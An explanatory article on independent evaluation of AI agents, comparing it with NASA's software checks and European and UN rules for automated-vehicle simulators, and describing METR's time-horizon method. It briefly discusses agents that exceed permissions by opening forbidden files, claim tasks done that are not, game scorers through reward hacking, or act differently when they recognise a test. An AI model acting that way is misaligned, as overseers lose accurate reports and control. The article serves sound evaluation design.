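# Independent third-party simulation environments for evaluating autonomous AI systems

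## What an evaluation environment contains and what independence means

An evaluation environment is an artificial setting in which people test an AI system by letting it act. It may be a simulated computer network, a set of software tasks, a game or a virtual road. Evaluators let the system work through many steps and score what it did. This method has become more important with the spread of AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out work with little supervision. Evaluators can use a written exam to test what a model knows about running an office network, but they have to watch it act to see what it does with an administrator's password.

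The companies that build these systems (the developers) commonly test them too. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an account of a workshop on outside testing, Rumman Chowdhury of the organisation Humane Intelligence criticises a practice in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves." The usual remedy is a third-party evaluator, an organisation separate from the developer that tests the system or checks the developer's own tests. But a formally separate evaluator may still work in a simulation that the developer built, on tasks that the developer has already seen, under a contract that gives the developer the final say over publication. Such arrangements affect how far readers can trust a passing result.

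### One agent test, part by part

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an AI agent can do routine office IT work without going beyond its permissions. The example is invented, but agent tests generally have the same parts. An employee of a fictional firm has left. The agent has to close her accounts, transfer her shared files to her manager and write to the manager when it is done. It has administrator rights, so it could also get into the payroll folder, which it has been told not to open.

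The evaluator first builds the simulated world, which consists of a few virtual machines that act as the firm's mail server, file store and staff directory, with invented employees and some months of invented email. A saved starting state lets every attempt begin from the same point. The task is the instruction to the agent and the conditions for success. The agent acts through its tools, which in this case are a command line, a mail client and the directory's control panel.

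A language model only produces text. The harness is the software that turns this text into action. It passes the model's commands to the tools, returns the results to the model, keeps a record of earlier steps and retries commands that fail. Containment is the set of technical barriers that keep the agent's actions inside the simulation, so that an email to a simulated manager cannot reach a real person.

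The agent then starts the task, and the logs record every command, reply and intermediate step. When the run ends, the scorer decides whether it counts as a success, a failure or a violation. The scorer can be a program, another AI model or a person. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, the state in which the run leaves the environment. A flight-booking agent may end with a message that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. In the office, likewise, the scorer should check whether the account is actually closed, and use the file store's access records to see whether the agent opened the payroll folder.

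Agents behave differently from run to run, so the evaluator repeats the task, say 50 times. The agent might do everything right in 44 runs, leave an account open in 4, and finish the job but also open the payroll folder in the other 2. The evaluator uses these counts to describe the agent's behavior in the report.

### How control over the parts tilts a result

The developer, the evaluator, a government body or a supplier of simulations could control any of these parts. Who controls them matters because each part involves choices among several defensible options. A developer that wants to release its product has a reason to judge the convenient option the most sensible, even if it isn't trying to cheat.

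A developer that builds the simulated office itself may well give it complete records and no contradictory instructions, because its engineers trained the agent on offices like that. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* advises evaluators to make the environment reflect real production conditions, and treats this as no less important than the tests. An agent may also recognise a crude simulation as a test and behave differently, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

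The main issue with tasks is prior knowledge. A developer that has seen the office task can tune the agent on it, or the task can end up in the training data by accident. Evaluators therefore use held-out tasks, which they keep from the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, goes further and calls for test environments in which the company under audit can neither observe nor influence the tests. Badly written tasks also cause trouble. Anthropic's engineers mention an audit of Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks, which showed that an agent can fail because a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the scorer checks only one location.

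The choice of tools can make a test meaningless. If the developer withholds administrator rights as a precaution, the agent cannot open the payroll folder, so a record of zero violations reflects only the agent's permissions.

The harness can raise or lower a score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks when the harness preserved the relevant context of a long run. A developer that wants to advertise an agent's skill has an incentive to use a strong harness, but in a test for a dangerous skill, a weak harness gives the more reassuring result. The developer's incentive to put effort into elicitation (drawing out the strongest performance or worst behaviour that a system can show) therefore depends on which result suits it. OpenAI now gives outside evaluators guidance on elicitation and asks them to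 run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This guards against weak testing by outsiders, but it also puts some of the developer's software into their tests.

Scorers make errors both against the agent and in its favour. Anthropic's engineers describe a run in which the company's Claude Opus 4.5 model solved a flight-booking problem through a loophole in the booking policy. The scorer recorded a failure, although the customer would have got a better solution. A developer will tend to notice and contest such an error. It has less reason to look for errors in its favour, such as a scorer counting an account as closed because the agent claimed so in its last message.

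Logs let others find those errors. An evaluator who receives only the scores cannot tell a proper success from reward hacking, in which the system scores well through a shortcut that does not demonstrate the ability being tested. OpenAI gives two outside testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, access to records of its models' intermediate reasoning, and they have used this access since GPT-5. How deeply they can check therefore depends partly on OpenAI's continued consent. The host of a test also decides how strictly to contain the agent. Cutting it off from the internet is prudent, but an agent that would normally look up documentation may then appear less capable than it is.

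The report leaves the most room for choice. In the office example, it could truthfully say that the agent "completed 92% of jobs" or that it "opened forbidden files in one run out of 25". Anthropic's engineers describe two standard measures that can differ even more. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. Both measures are legitimate, but an office that relies on the agent every day needs to know the lower figure.

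### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Software engineers dealt with this problem long before AI agents existed. When a software error could kill people or destroy a spacecraft, customers often hire a separate team for verification (showing that the software matches its specification) and validation (showing that it does its intended job). The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) defines the independence of such a team in its standard 1012. The 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) distinguishes three kinds of independence: technical, managerial and financial. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) covers hardware and whole systems as well as software.

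Technical independence means that the checking team uses staff who took no part in the development, works out for itself what the problem is and how the system solves it, and uses its own test and analysis tools. IEEE's reason is that a fresh viewpoint catches subtle errors that people close to the work overlook. If a separate simulation would cost too much, the standard lets the team share the developer's, provided that it first runs qualification tests to make sure the shared tool does not mask errors in the software. For example, an evaluator who borrows the developer's simulated office could run a simple script that deliberately opens the payroll folder and check whether the scorer reports a violation.

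Managerial independence means that an organisation outside both the development team and the programme's management is responsible for the checking. That organisation decides which parts to test, which techniques and schedule to use, and which problems to pursue. It reports its findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time. It does not need the developers' approval to do so, and they may not pressure it, directly or indirectly.

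Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the checking budget. IEEE's concern is that a developer in difficulty may divert the money, so that the checkers never finish, or use the budget to pressure them. In AI testing, the prospect of future business can also create pressure. Brundage and colleagues argue that payment should not depend on the result, but that this is not enough, since an auditor may still believe that the next contract, or continued access to the models, depends on favourable findings.

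An organisation can have one kind of independence and lack another. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a study of the Space Shuttle's software, describes a safety office at the Johnson Space Center that was managerially independent of the Shuttle programme because it reported to the centre's director, but not financially independent because part of its funding came from the programme. IEEE treats independence as a matter of degree, and grades common arrangements from fully separate teams down to teams embedded among the developers. The Air Force told the study's committee that findings take longer to arrive the farther the checking team is from daily development. However, the committee warned that teams close to the developers face peer pressure and may approve a faulty group decision without noticing.

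IEEE's definitions assume that the checking team can run the software. That is often doubtful with a large AI model, because the developer keeps the model on its own servers and serious testing needs a great deal of computing power. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds infrastructure suppliers to the parties that can exert undue influence. It defines evaluators as independent if they can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or those suppliers. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and keep doing so over time.

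Adan and colleagues separate design authority (who decides what to test and how) from infrastructure authority (who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access). Their main example is a 2025 joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes tested AI agents. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the published record shows no Kenyan runs of the models. In the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues examined, evaluators with design authority but no infrastructure authority were never more than partly independent. The sample is small, and the finding follows partly from their definition of independence, which requires that an evaluator can carry on without a supplier's consent. Still, the distinction covers a case that IEEE's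 three kinds of independence leave out, in which an evaluator designs the whole test but cannot run it.

### Expertise, access, transparency and validity

None of this makes a test good. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a study of bodies that would check AI systems under a public designation, treats evaluators' expertise, their access, the validity of their methods and their financial independence as separate questions. The separation makes sense because a test can have one of these qualities and lack another.

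Expertise is the easiest to separate from independence. An evaluator with no ties to the developer could still write a faulty harness for the office test. If the mail tool broke halfway through and the agent never got near the payroll folder, the evaluator would report no violations, and the result would be worthless despite the evaluator's independence. The developer's own engineers, who are not independent in any sense, would probably have spotted the fault within an hour.

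Limited access can also undermine an evaluation. An evaluator who can only query the public version of a model may see it refuse a dangerous request without knowing whether the model lacks the skill or a safeguard blocked it. Brundage and colleagues therefore hold that finding the upper limit of a system's risks requires versions without the safety guardrails. Conversely, some contractors have free access to a company's systems but need its permission to publish their findings.

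Transparency means that others can see how the test worked. A developer that publishes every task, log and score from its own office test is transparent without being independent. An independent evaluator may have good reasons to keep some material secret. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarises a paper by its Canadian counterpart that argues for openness about a test's purpose and method, but for withholding sensitive material such as chemical, biological or cyber test data. Publishing that material could help people misuse it, and could spoil the test by letting the answers into training data.

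Validity is the degree to which a result supports the claim people draw from it. It depends on what the test measures, whereas independence concerns whether anyone had the motive and opportunity to bias the result. A fully independent evaluator could test an agent in an office with no payroll folder or other tempting files, correctly report no violations, and conclude without support that the agent respects its permissions. A developer can also design a valid test of its own product, though outsiders have less reason to take its word for it. OpenAI asks that an evaluation report state the claim the test was meant to support and how the evaluators looked for reward hacking, broken tasks and other hazards. That information would help readers judge validity, whoever ran the test.

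### What developers use outside assessors for

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, describes how its members use third-party assessments, which it divides by function into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The assessor re-runs the developer's tests, reviews whether they are designed to measure what the developer says they measure, or examines the whole argument from the evidence to the safety conclusion. In the office example, this could mean repeating the 50 runs with the same prompts and scorer. Robustness means testing the same safety claim with methods the assessor chooses. The assessor might build a different office, or have a specialist try to trick the agent into opening the payroll folder. Supplementation means lending the developer skills or staff it lacks, such as an expert on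 payroll fraud who helps write tasks.

These approaches differ considerably in how much independence they bring. The Frontier Model Forum notes that replication can expose mistakes in the original set-up and sensitivity to small wording changes that the developer's team never tried. But a replication reuses the developer's simulated office, so it also lacks anything missing from the original. A design review can catch such gaps, but not faults that appear only when the test runs. Robustness work comes closest to what IEEE means by technical independence. Supplementation is hardly a check, and the Forum describes it as less concerned with evaluating safety claims than with designing specialised tests or adding capacity. In any of these cases, a company could truthfully announce that an outside organisation "took part in testing".

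The Forum generally holds that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal ones. Internal teams know their systems and how they were built, while outsiders bring other methods, specialist knowledge and a fresh perspective. The Forum adds that few outside organisations can yet do this work and that results are hard to compare because the field lacks technical standards. This is a convincing case for keeping internal tests. The Forum would also accept sufficiently independent internal assessors even for open-ended testing, but Brundage and colleagues consider a company's internal audit team, by itself, too close to the company to give credible assurance.

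Independence also depends on who sets the terms of the test. According to the Forum, developers engage assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals." IEEE, by contrast, assigns decisions about timing and depth to the checking team. A developer that can choose who runs a test and when may also be able to choose which results the public sees.

### The value of one clean result

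A calculation with hypothetical numbers illustrates how much that last choice can matter. Suppose 20% of systems of a certain type are unsafe, so a group of 1,000 has 200 unsafe systems and 800 safe ones. A test catches 70% of the unsafe systems and wrongly passes the other 30%. It also passes 95% of the safe systems.

If everyone agrees in advance on a single test and its result comes out whatever it is, the steps are:

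- unsafe systems that pass: 200 × 0.30 = 60
- safe systems that pass: 800 × 0.95 = 760
- unsafe share of the systems that pass: 60 ÷ (60 + 760) ≈ 7%

A pass has lowered the chance that the system is unsafe from 20% to about 7%, which is a real gain. Suppose instead that the developer commissions four tests from four evaluators, whose errors are unrelated to one another, and shows the public only a clean result:

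- chance that an unsafe system fails all four tests: 0.70⁴ ≈ 0.24
- chance that it passes at least one: 1 − 0.24 = 0.76
- unsafe systems with a clean result to show: 200 × 0.76 = 152
- safe systems with a clean result to show: practically all 800, since the chance of a safe system failing all four is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million
- unsafe share of the systems with a clean result: 152 ÷ (152 + 800) ≈ 16%

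The clean result now lowers the chance only from 20% to about 16%. With ten tests instead of four, the figure would be between 19% and 20%, and the public would learn almost nothing from the clean result. A reader who does not know about the unpublished tests will still think the risk is 7%. This can happen even if every evaluator did honest and competent work and the published report is entirely accurate.

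The hidden results would have been informative. If the public learned that the system had passed one test and failed three, the same arithmetic would put the chance that it is unsafe above 99%. If it had passed all four, the chance would be about 0.25%.

Managerial independence removes the difference between 7% and 16%, because it lets the evaluators decide what to report without the developer's approval. IEEE's wording would have to be extended, since it obliges the checking team to report to the programme's managers, and informing the public would require giving the evaluator a right to publish. Technical independence does not remove the difference, because all four evaluators may have used their own staff and simulations. It does affect how much the extra tests are worth. If all four had borrowed the same simulated office with the same blind spot, an unsafe agent that passed one test because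 of it would pass the rest, and four published passes would be little more evidence of safety than one. Financial independence is not enough either. A neutral fund could pay all four evaluators, and the developer could still withhold three reports if the contracts allowed it. Funding matters indirectly, because an evaluator that hopes for another contract may not use its right to publish.

How often developers hold back results is unknown, and confidential contracts make it difficult for an outsider to find out. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessments generally run under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They also report that in some cases the public does not even learn who the evaluator was. They recommend standard terms of engagement,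 partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

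## Independent simulators for spacecraft and simulated tests for automated vehicles

The question of who should build the simulator is older than AI agents, and two fields have answered it differently. NASA has a separate organisation check its most critical software, and that organisation builds its own simulators. European car regulators let the manufacturer build the simulator and have outsiders judge whether its results are believable.

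### NASA's facility in West Virginia

*NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), an audit report by the NASA Office of Inspector General, traces the history of the Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Program from the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. A presidential commission investigated the accident, and NASA set up a central safety office that year. In 1988 the National Research Council learned that the company that had written the Shuttle's software had also verified and validated it. The council recommended giving that job to bodies outside the Shuttle programme and the NASA centres that developed and operated the Shuttle. The safety office therefore took charge of the new programme, which NASA dates to 1993. The programme is based in Fairmont, West Virginia, a location that SpaceNews credits largely to Robert Byrd, the West Virginia senator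 who then chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee.

The people who run a spacecraft project neither commission nor pay for the independent checks on its software. NASA's chief engineer collects a list of software under development across the agency and picks the projects where failure is most likely and would do the most damage. A board under the head of the safety office then recommends which of these projects' checks to fund. NASA's mission directorates have seats on the board, so the developers' side has a say, but the money comes from the Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Program's own budget, and a project that falls behind schedule cannot take it to catch up.

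That budget has never been large enough. For 2014 the board identified 17 projects, and the president's budget request would have covered only nine. Congress added $7.8 million, which paid for four more. The remaining four had to accept the risk or reduce it another way.

The NASA Office of Inspector General reports that in 2009 NASA identified the software of TDRS-K, a satellite that relays data from other spacecraft, as a candidate for independent checking but had no money for it. The project's managers arranged extra checks instead. The checkers were technically independent of the software's developers, but the project controlled their work and budget. After launch, the flight software let noise from a gyro (the instrument that senses the satellite's orientation) interfere with orbit operations, and the satellite had trouble reaching its proper orbit. Ground controllers had to send up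 a software change.

This is suggestive, but it is only one case. The auditors concede that the IV&V Program might also have missed the fault, although it had listed reaching orbit as a high-risk function and could have checked the gyro's control software. TDRS-L, the next satellite in the same series, was one of the four projects left without funding in 2014.

Separate funding protects the checkers from the projects they check, but not from the government that funds both. Beard (2025) reported in *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut* that the Trump administration's 2026 budget request would reduce the facility's funding from $43.3 million to $13.8 million, and that members of Congress from West Virginia were trying to prevent the cut.

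### Five forms of independent checking

IEEE's standard on verification and validation describes the five most common ways to organise the work, as well as the three kinds of independence introduced in the previous section. The table follows the 2004 edition.

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical independence | Managerial independence | Financial independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | An organisation separate from the developer | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
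| Modified | A separate team that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who wrote the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who mainly check that colleagues follow procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

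Each departure from the classical form has some advantage. In the modified form, the customer saves time by letting the main contractor manage everything, including the checkers, but the checkers then report to a company that did some or all of the development. Integrated teams review unfinished work and sit in on the developers' inspections, so they report findings quickly, but they may come to see the problem as the developers do. Internal teams know the software well, but they tend to share the assumptions and tools that led the developers to miss an error, and the development group controls their budget.

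IEEE notes that regulations and standards generally require the classical form where a failure could kill people or end the mission, and it considers the modified form appropriate for the next level down. "Embedded" in this table refers to the developer's own employees, so the arrangement is weaker than using outside assessors who work inside the company, as some AI companies now do.

NASA's program comes closest to the classical form. The extra checks on TDRS-K had only technical independence and do not match any of the five forms.

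### How JSTAR builds and uses a simulated spacecraft

The simulators come from JSTAR (Jon McBride Software Testing and Research), a team within the IV&V Program. According to NASA's *Jon McBride Software Testing and Research*, the team builds virtual spacecraft and runs the real spacecraft's software in them before launch. An early example, GO-SIM, simulated a satellite that measures rain and snow, and it received an honourable mention in NASA's software competition in 2012. Morris's *NASA Operational Simulator (NOS)* presents a reusable architecture that was used in GO-SIM and the simulator for the James Webb Space Telescope.

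The Webb simulator, JIST (JWST Integrated Simulation and Test), is an all-software system that can run on a single personal computer, according to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs. It simulates the flight computers, the instruments and the space environment. The flight software runs on it unmodified, which matters because a version adapted for testing might behave differently from the one that flies. Testers can load any version of the flight software, save the state of the whole simulation, and introduce faults from the same kind of test procedures that the ground system uses.

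The team used JIST for what NASA calls risk reduction scenarios, critical actions that it thought needed additional testing. One example in NASA's *JSTAR Risk Reduction Scenarios* is a stuck thruster. In a simulator, a tester can introduce the fault without endangering the real telescope, watch how the software responds, then restore the saved state and try again with a different version.

Outsiders can see from a list of scenarios what the team considered worth testing. To judge how much JIST added, they would need a record of faults it exposed that the telescope's developers had missed. Webb's success in orbit does not show how much JIST contributed, because the developers ran tests too.

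JIST was also less separate from the project than its origin suggests. It relied on the telescope's own ground system and on that system's databases of commands and telemetry (the measurements a spacecraft sends home). If one of those databases had contained an error, the simulator could have reproduced it instead of exposing it. According to NASA's *IV&V JSTAR Projects*, JSTAR tests the flight software of Orion, NASA's crew capsule, on a simulator developed by Lockheed Martin, the capsule's main contractor. IEEE's rule on shared tools permits this, but relying on the contractor's simulator makes the technical independence weaker than it was for Webb.

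### Why road tests cannot settle the safety of automated cars

Unlike the builders of a space telescope, a carmaker can test its product where it will be used. But human drivers cause few deaths per mile, so it takes a very long time to show that a machine does no worse. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how long.

American traffic in 2013 produced 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let *F* be the chance of a fatal failure in any single mile and *R* = 1 − *F* the chance of getting through that mile without one. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then *R*ⁿ. Kalra and Paddock ask how large *n* must be before a clean record supports, with confidence *C*, the claim that the vehicle is no worse than the benchmark:

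- *C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ, so *n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*)
- for 95% confidence, ln(1 − 0.95) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996
- for the human death rate, ln(*R*) = ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ −0.0000000109
- *n* ≈ 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet with the same fatality rate as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover about 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

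The figure of 275 million miles is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the general formula gives about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculate how many miles it would take to estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than only show that it is below a limit. For a fleet with the human death rate, this requires about 8.8 billion miles, which would involve about 96 deaths and take the same hundred cars some 400 years. Injury rates can be tested in fewer miles because injuries are more common, with human drivers causing 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. A fleet could show that it meets that benchmark with a little under 4 million injury-free miles.

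The formula also assumes that the vehicle stays the same. Strictly applied, it would require a developer that changes its driving software every few weeks to restart its mileage count each time. Commercial driverless taxis can collect mileage much faster than test fleets could in 2016, but only after someone has decided to let them carry passengers.

A simulator can repeat a rare and dangerous situation, such as a child running out between parked cars, thousands of times with small variations. The results depend on how accurately it models the child, the brakes and the camera, so somebody has to check the simulator. A developer also cannot put 275 million simulated miles into the formula as if they were real ones, because they show only how the car copes with the traffic the simulator's programmers imagined.

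### How European assessors judge a manufacturer's simulator

In the European Union, a manufacturer with a new vehicle design needs type approval, a certificate from a national authority that the design meets the rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs approval of the automated driving system in vehicles that can drive without a human. The authority can use a technical service, an outside test organisation, to do the assessment. The manufacturer provides the simulator, and an annex to the EU's general rules on vehicle approval, *Conditions for the use of virtual testing methods*, expressly makes the manufacturer responsible for supplying the mathematical model.

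The assessors therefore have to decide how far to trust the results of a tool that belongs to the company they are assessing. The regulation calls this a credibility assessment, and its parts can be ordered as follows.

To define the simulator's purpose, the manufacturer states what it can do, which driving scenarios it covers and why it is valid for them. A model that is good enough for following another car on a dry motorway may be useless for a wet roundabout.

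Simulators change often, so the manufacturer must document what changed in each release and who accepted it. It must also store every version that produced data for the approval and be able to trace each result to its version. Without these records, a company could adjust the simulator after a bad result and present the new result without disclosing the change.

The manufacturer must show why it trusts the staff who validate the simulator and the staff who use it to test the car. Even with a good model, a team that does not know the model's limits can draw the wrong conclusions. If part of the simulator comes from a supplier, the manufacturer must explain how it made sure of that part's quality.

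The assessors examine how the manufacturer describes and analyses the model, and where its input data came from. Every model leaves things out, and the regulation allows this on the assumption that the omissions do not significantly affect the intended use. Whether they do depends on the case. The regulation gives low sunlight that dazzles a camera as an example of a critical condition, so leaving out glare would be a serious flaw in a model of a car that steers by camera.

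Verification checks whether a simulator does what its specification requires. A simulator can pass and still represent real roads poorly if the specification is wrong.

The manufacturer must also show how the simulator's results correlate with tests of a real vehicle. Suppose a dummy cyclist crosses the lane at 15 km/h, one of the scenarios in the regulation. The car stops 3.0 metres short of the dummy on the track and 3.3 metres short in the simulator. If the manufacturer had set a tolerance of half a metre, the simulator would pass. (The distances and the tolerance are invented.) A careful assessor would also compare the intermediate steps, because a simulated car that detects the cyclist too late but has unrealistically strong brakes could stop in about the right place. The two errors would no longer cancel out on a wet road.

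**Limits of use.** The assessment ends by defining the range of conditions within which the authority will accept the simulator's results as evidence.

By Kalra and Paddock's formula, an assessor would need 59 track comparisons to show, with 95% confidence, that the simulator is wrong in fewer than 5% of a certain class of scenarios. This assumes that the assessor picks the scenarios at random from the class and that the simulator agrees with the track in all of them. That many comparisons is manageable, but the result doesn't cover scenarios outside the class. The regulation allows simulation in particular for situations that are difficult to stage on a track or a real road, where the assessor has the fewest physical tests to compare with. The assessor therefore always has to extrapolate, to some extent, from easy cases to hard ones.

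The regulation limits the damage by requiring a minimum set of physical tests, which simulated results cannot replace and which the authority must carry out or witness. For example, the car has to keep its lane for at least five minutes and avoid a pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h. The authority also chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, and can ask for additional scenarios. The manufacturer knows the published list of tests but does not pick these values. This gives the authority some of the benefit of held-out tasks and part of the managerial independence it lacks over the simulator.

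The assessors' expertise is a weak point. The regulation's competence clause requires qualifications in two automotive safety standards and an understanding of the link to cybersecurity. It does not list simulation separately, although judging a simulator of cameras and radar is a specialised skill.

So far, the EU has applied these rules to small numbers of vehicles. Under the scheme for fully automated vehicles, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for lifting this limit, starting with cars that park themselves, and added technical requirements for automated parking. It did not change the principles for assessing simulators.

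### The United Nations rules of 2026

Much of the world's vehicle regulation comes from a United Nations body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. At its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, the forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems and a companion global technical regulation. The regulation will be numbered 185, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* reports that Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States backed the new rules, and that the regulation was expected to enter into force about a month later.

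The UN rules also start from the manufacturer's own evidence. Under the proposed companion text, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system and test virtually, on tracks and on real roads. They must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the system can do the whole driving task safely, and then monitor and report on their vehicles in use. The drafting group had worked since at least July 2024 on provisions for judging the credibility of "a manufacturer's virtual testing" (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2024). The UN had already attached similar principles to its regulation on driver assistance, where a human remains responsible for the car.

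How strict the UN rules are in practice will depend on the countries that apply them. Under type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it, but in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and a common technical text does not by itself require an outside assessor. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

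### Building a separate simulator or auditing the maker's

NASA's approach is expensive. The IV&V Program spent $37.5 million in 2013, about a third of it on running the facility and the program rather than checking software. Part of this was avoidable. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that NASA had paid $82.8 million over 20 years to operate and maintain a building owned by a university's research corporation, though it had no legal obligation to do so. Even without that expense, NASA would have had to build, staff and update its simulators. A car regulator that copied this approach would need to simulate every manufacturer's sensors and software and update each simulation as the product changed. NASA keeps the work manageable by checking only its most critical projects.

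A separate simulator also needs the maker's data. NASA is the customer for its spacecraft, so it can obtain flight software and command databases from its projects. To simulate a company's radar properly, a regulator would need confidential details of how the radar works, and probably a legal power to demand them. If the regulator had to guess those details, a wrong guess might cause a simulated crash even when the car had no fault, and the manufacturer would be right to object.

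The audited simulator avoids both problems because the manufacturer, which knows the car best, builds and pays for it. However, the assessors then depend on the manufacturer's view of what can go wrong. They can check whether the documents are complete and whether the simulator matches the track, but it is much harder to notice something that nobody thought to model. If the engineers who designed a car's camera did not consider glare from a wet road, they probably left it out of the simulator as well. The car would then pass thousands of simulated tests but fail on the street, because neither the camera's design nor the tests account for glare. IEEE attributes this weakness to internal checking, and having outsiders review the documents only partly corrects it.

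A second simulator would help most with errors of this type. For reused software, IEEE discusses building an independent model of the software and comparing the two. It warns that an error in the model can hide a similar error in the software, but considers it unlikely that two independent sources would make the same mistake. That is reasonable if the sources are independent, but less convincing when both teams work from the same databases, as with JIST, or when the checkers run the contractor's own simulator, as with Orion.

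For cars, auditing the manufacturer's simulator is probably the better choice, mainly because assessors can check its results against the real vehicle on a test track. An evaluator who audits a developer's simulated office for AI agents has no such check unless the developer shares records of how its agents behave in real offices. Without that comparison, the audit can show that the simulation is carefully made, but hardly that it is accurate.

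An authority could also combine the two designs by accepting the maker's audited simulator for most scenarios and building its own for the few where an error would kill people and a track test is impossible. NASA already allocates its checking similarly, according to the likelihood and severity of failure.

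## METR: a nonprofit that builds its own tasks

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that assembles a set of tasks, pays people to attempt them, and measures how well AI agents do on the same tasks. Like NASA's checkers, METR builds its own tests, but it works without its own copy of the system it is testing, which evaluators of AI agents usually cannot get.

METR grew out of ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, which was directed by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that the centre hired Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, to lead the project, and that the team became a separate organisation under its current name in 2023. Barnes still runs it.

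### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR expresses an agent's ability as a length of time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task it should complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. Agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may need far less time than the expert.

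The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a success condition that a program can check. To time a task, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them largely the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, because a single slow worker distorts it less than an ordinary average. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours.

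METR thinks its times are probably too long, because an employee who already knows the code would be quicker than a contractor seeing it for the first time. Leaving out the people who failed may lower the times, since those people would presumably have needed longer than the ones who finished.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates an agent's success rate to the human time. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the agent's 50% horizon and *k* the steepness of the curve, then:

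- chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

The fitting procedure finds the *h* and *k* that best match the agent's results. Suppose that for some agent *h* comes out at 4 hours and *k* at 1:

- 1-hour task: 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 80%
- 4-hour task: 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 50%
- 16-hour task: 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%

This agent has a 50% horizon of four hours but an 80% horizon of only one hour. METR publishes both figures but not a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be sensitive to every broken task.

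The curve does not show how much a model's success varies between tasks of the same length. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at a little over two hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### METR's harness and its move to shared software

METR also chooses the harness, which it calls a scaffold. It first tries a model on a small set of practice tasks to pick a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The options include general-purpose harnesses such as ReAct and the developers' own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. METR then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set. Keeping the two sets separate prevents METR from tuning the harness to the test tasks. METR uses both software and staff to check for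 reward hacking, and several people review the suspicious runs. The whole process normally takes at least one to two weeks.

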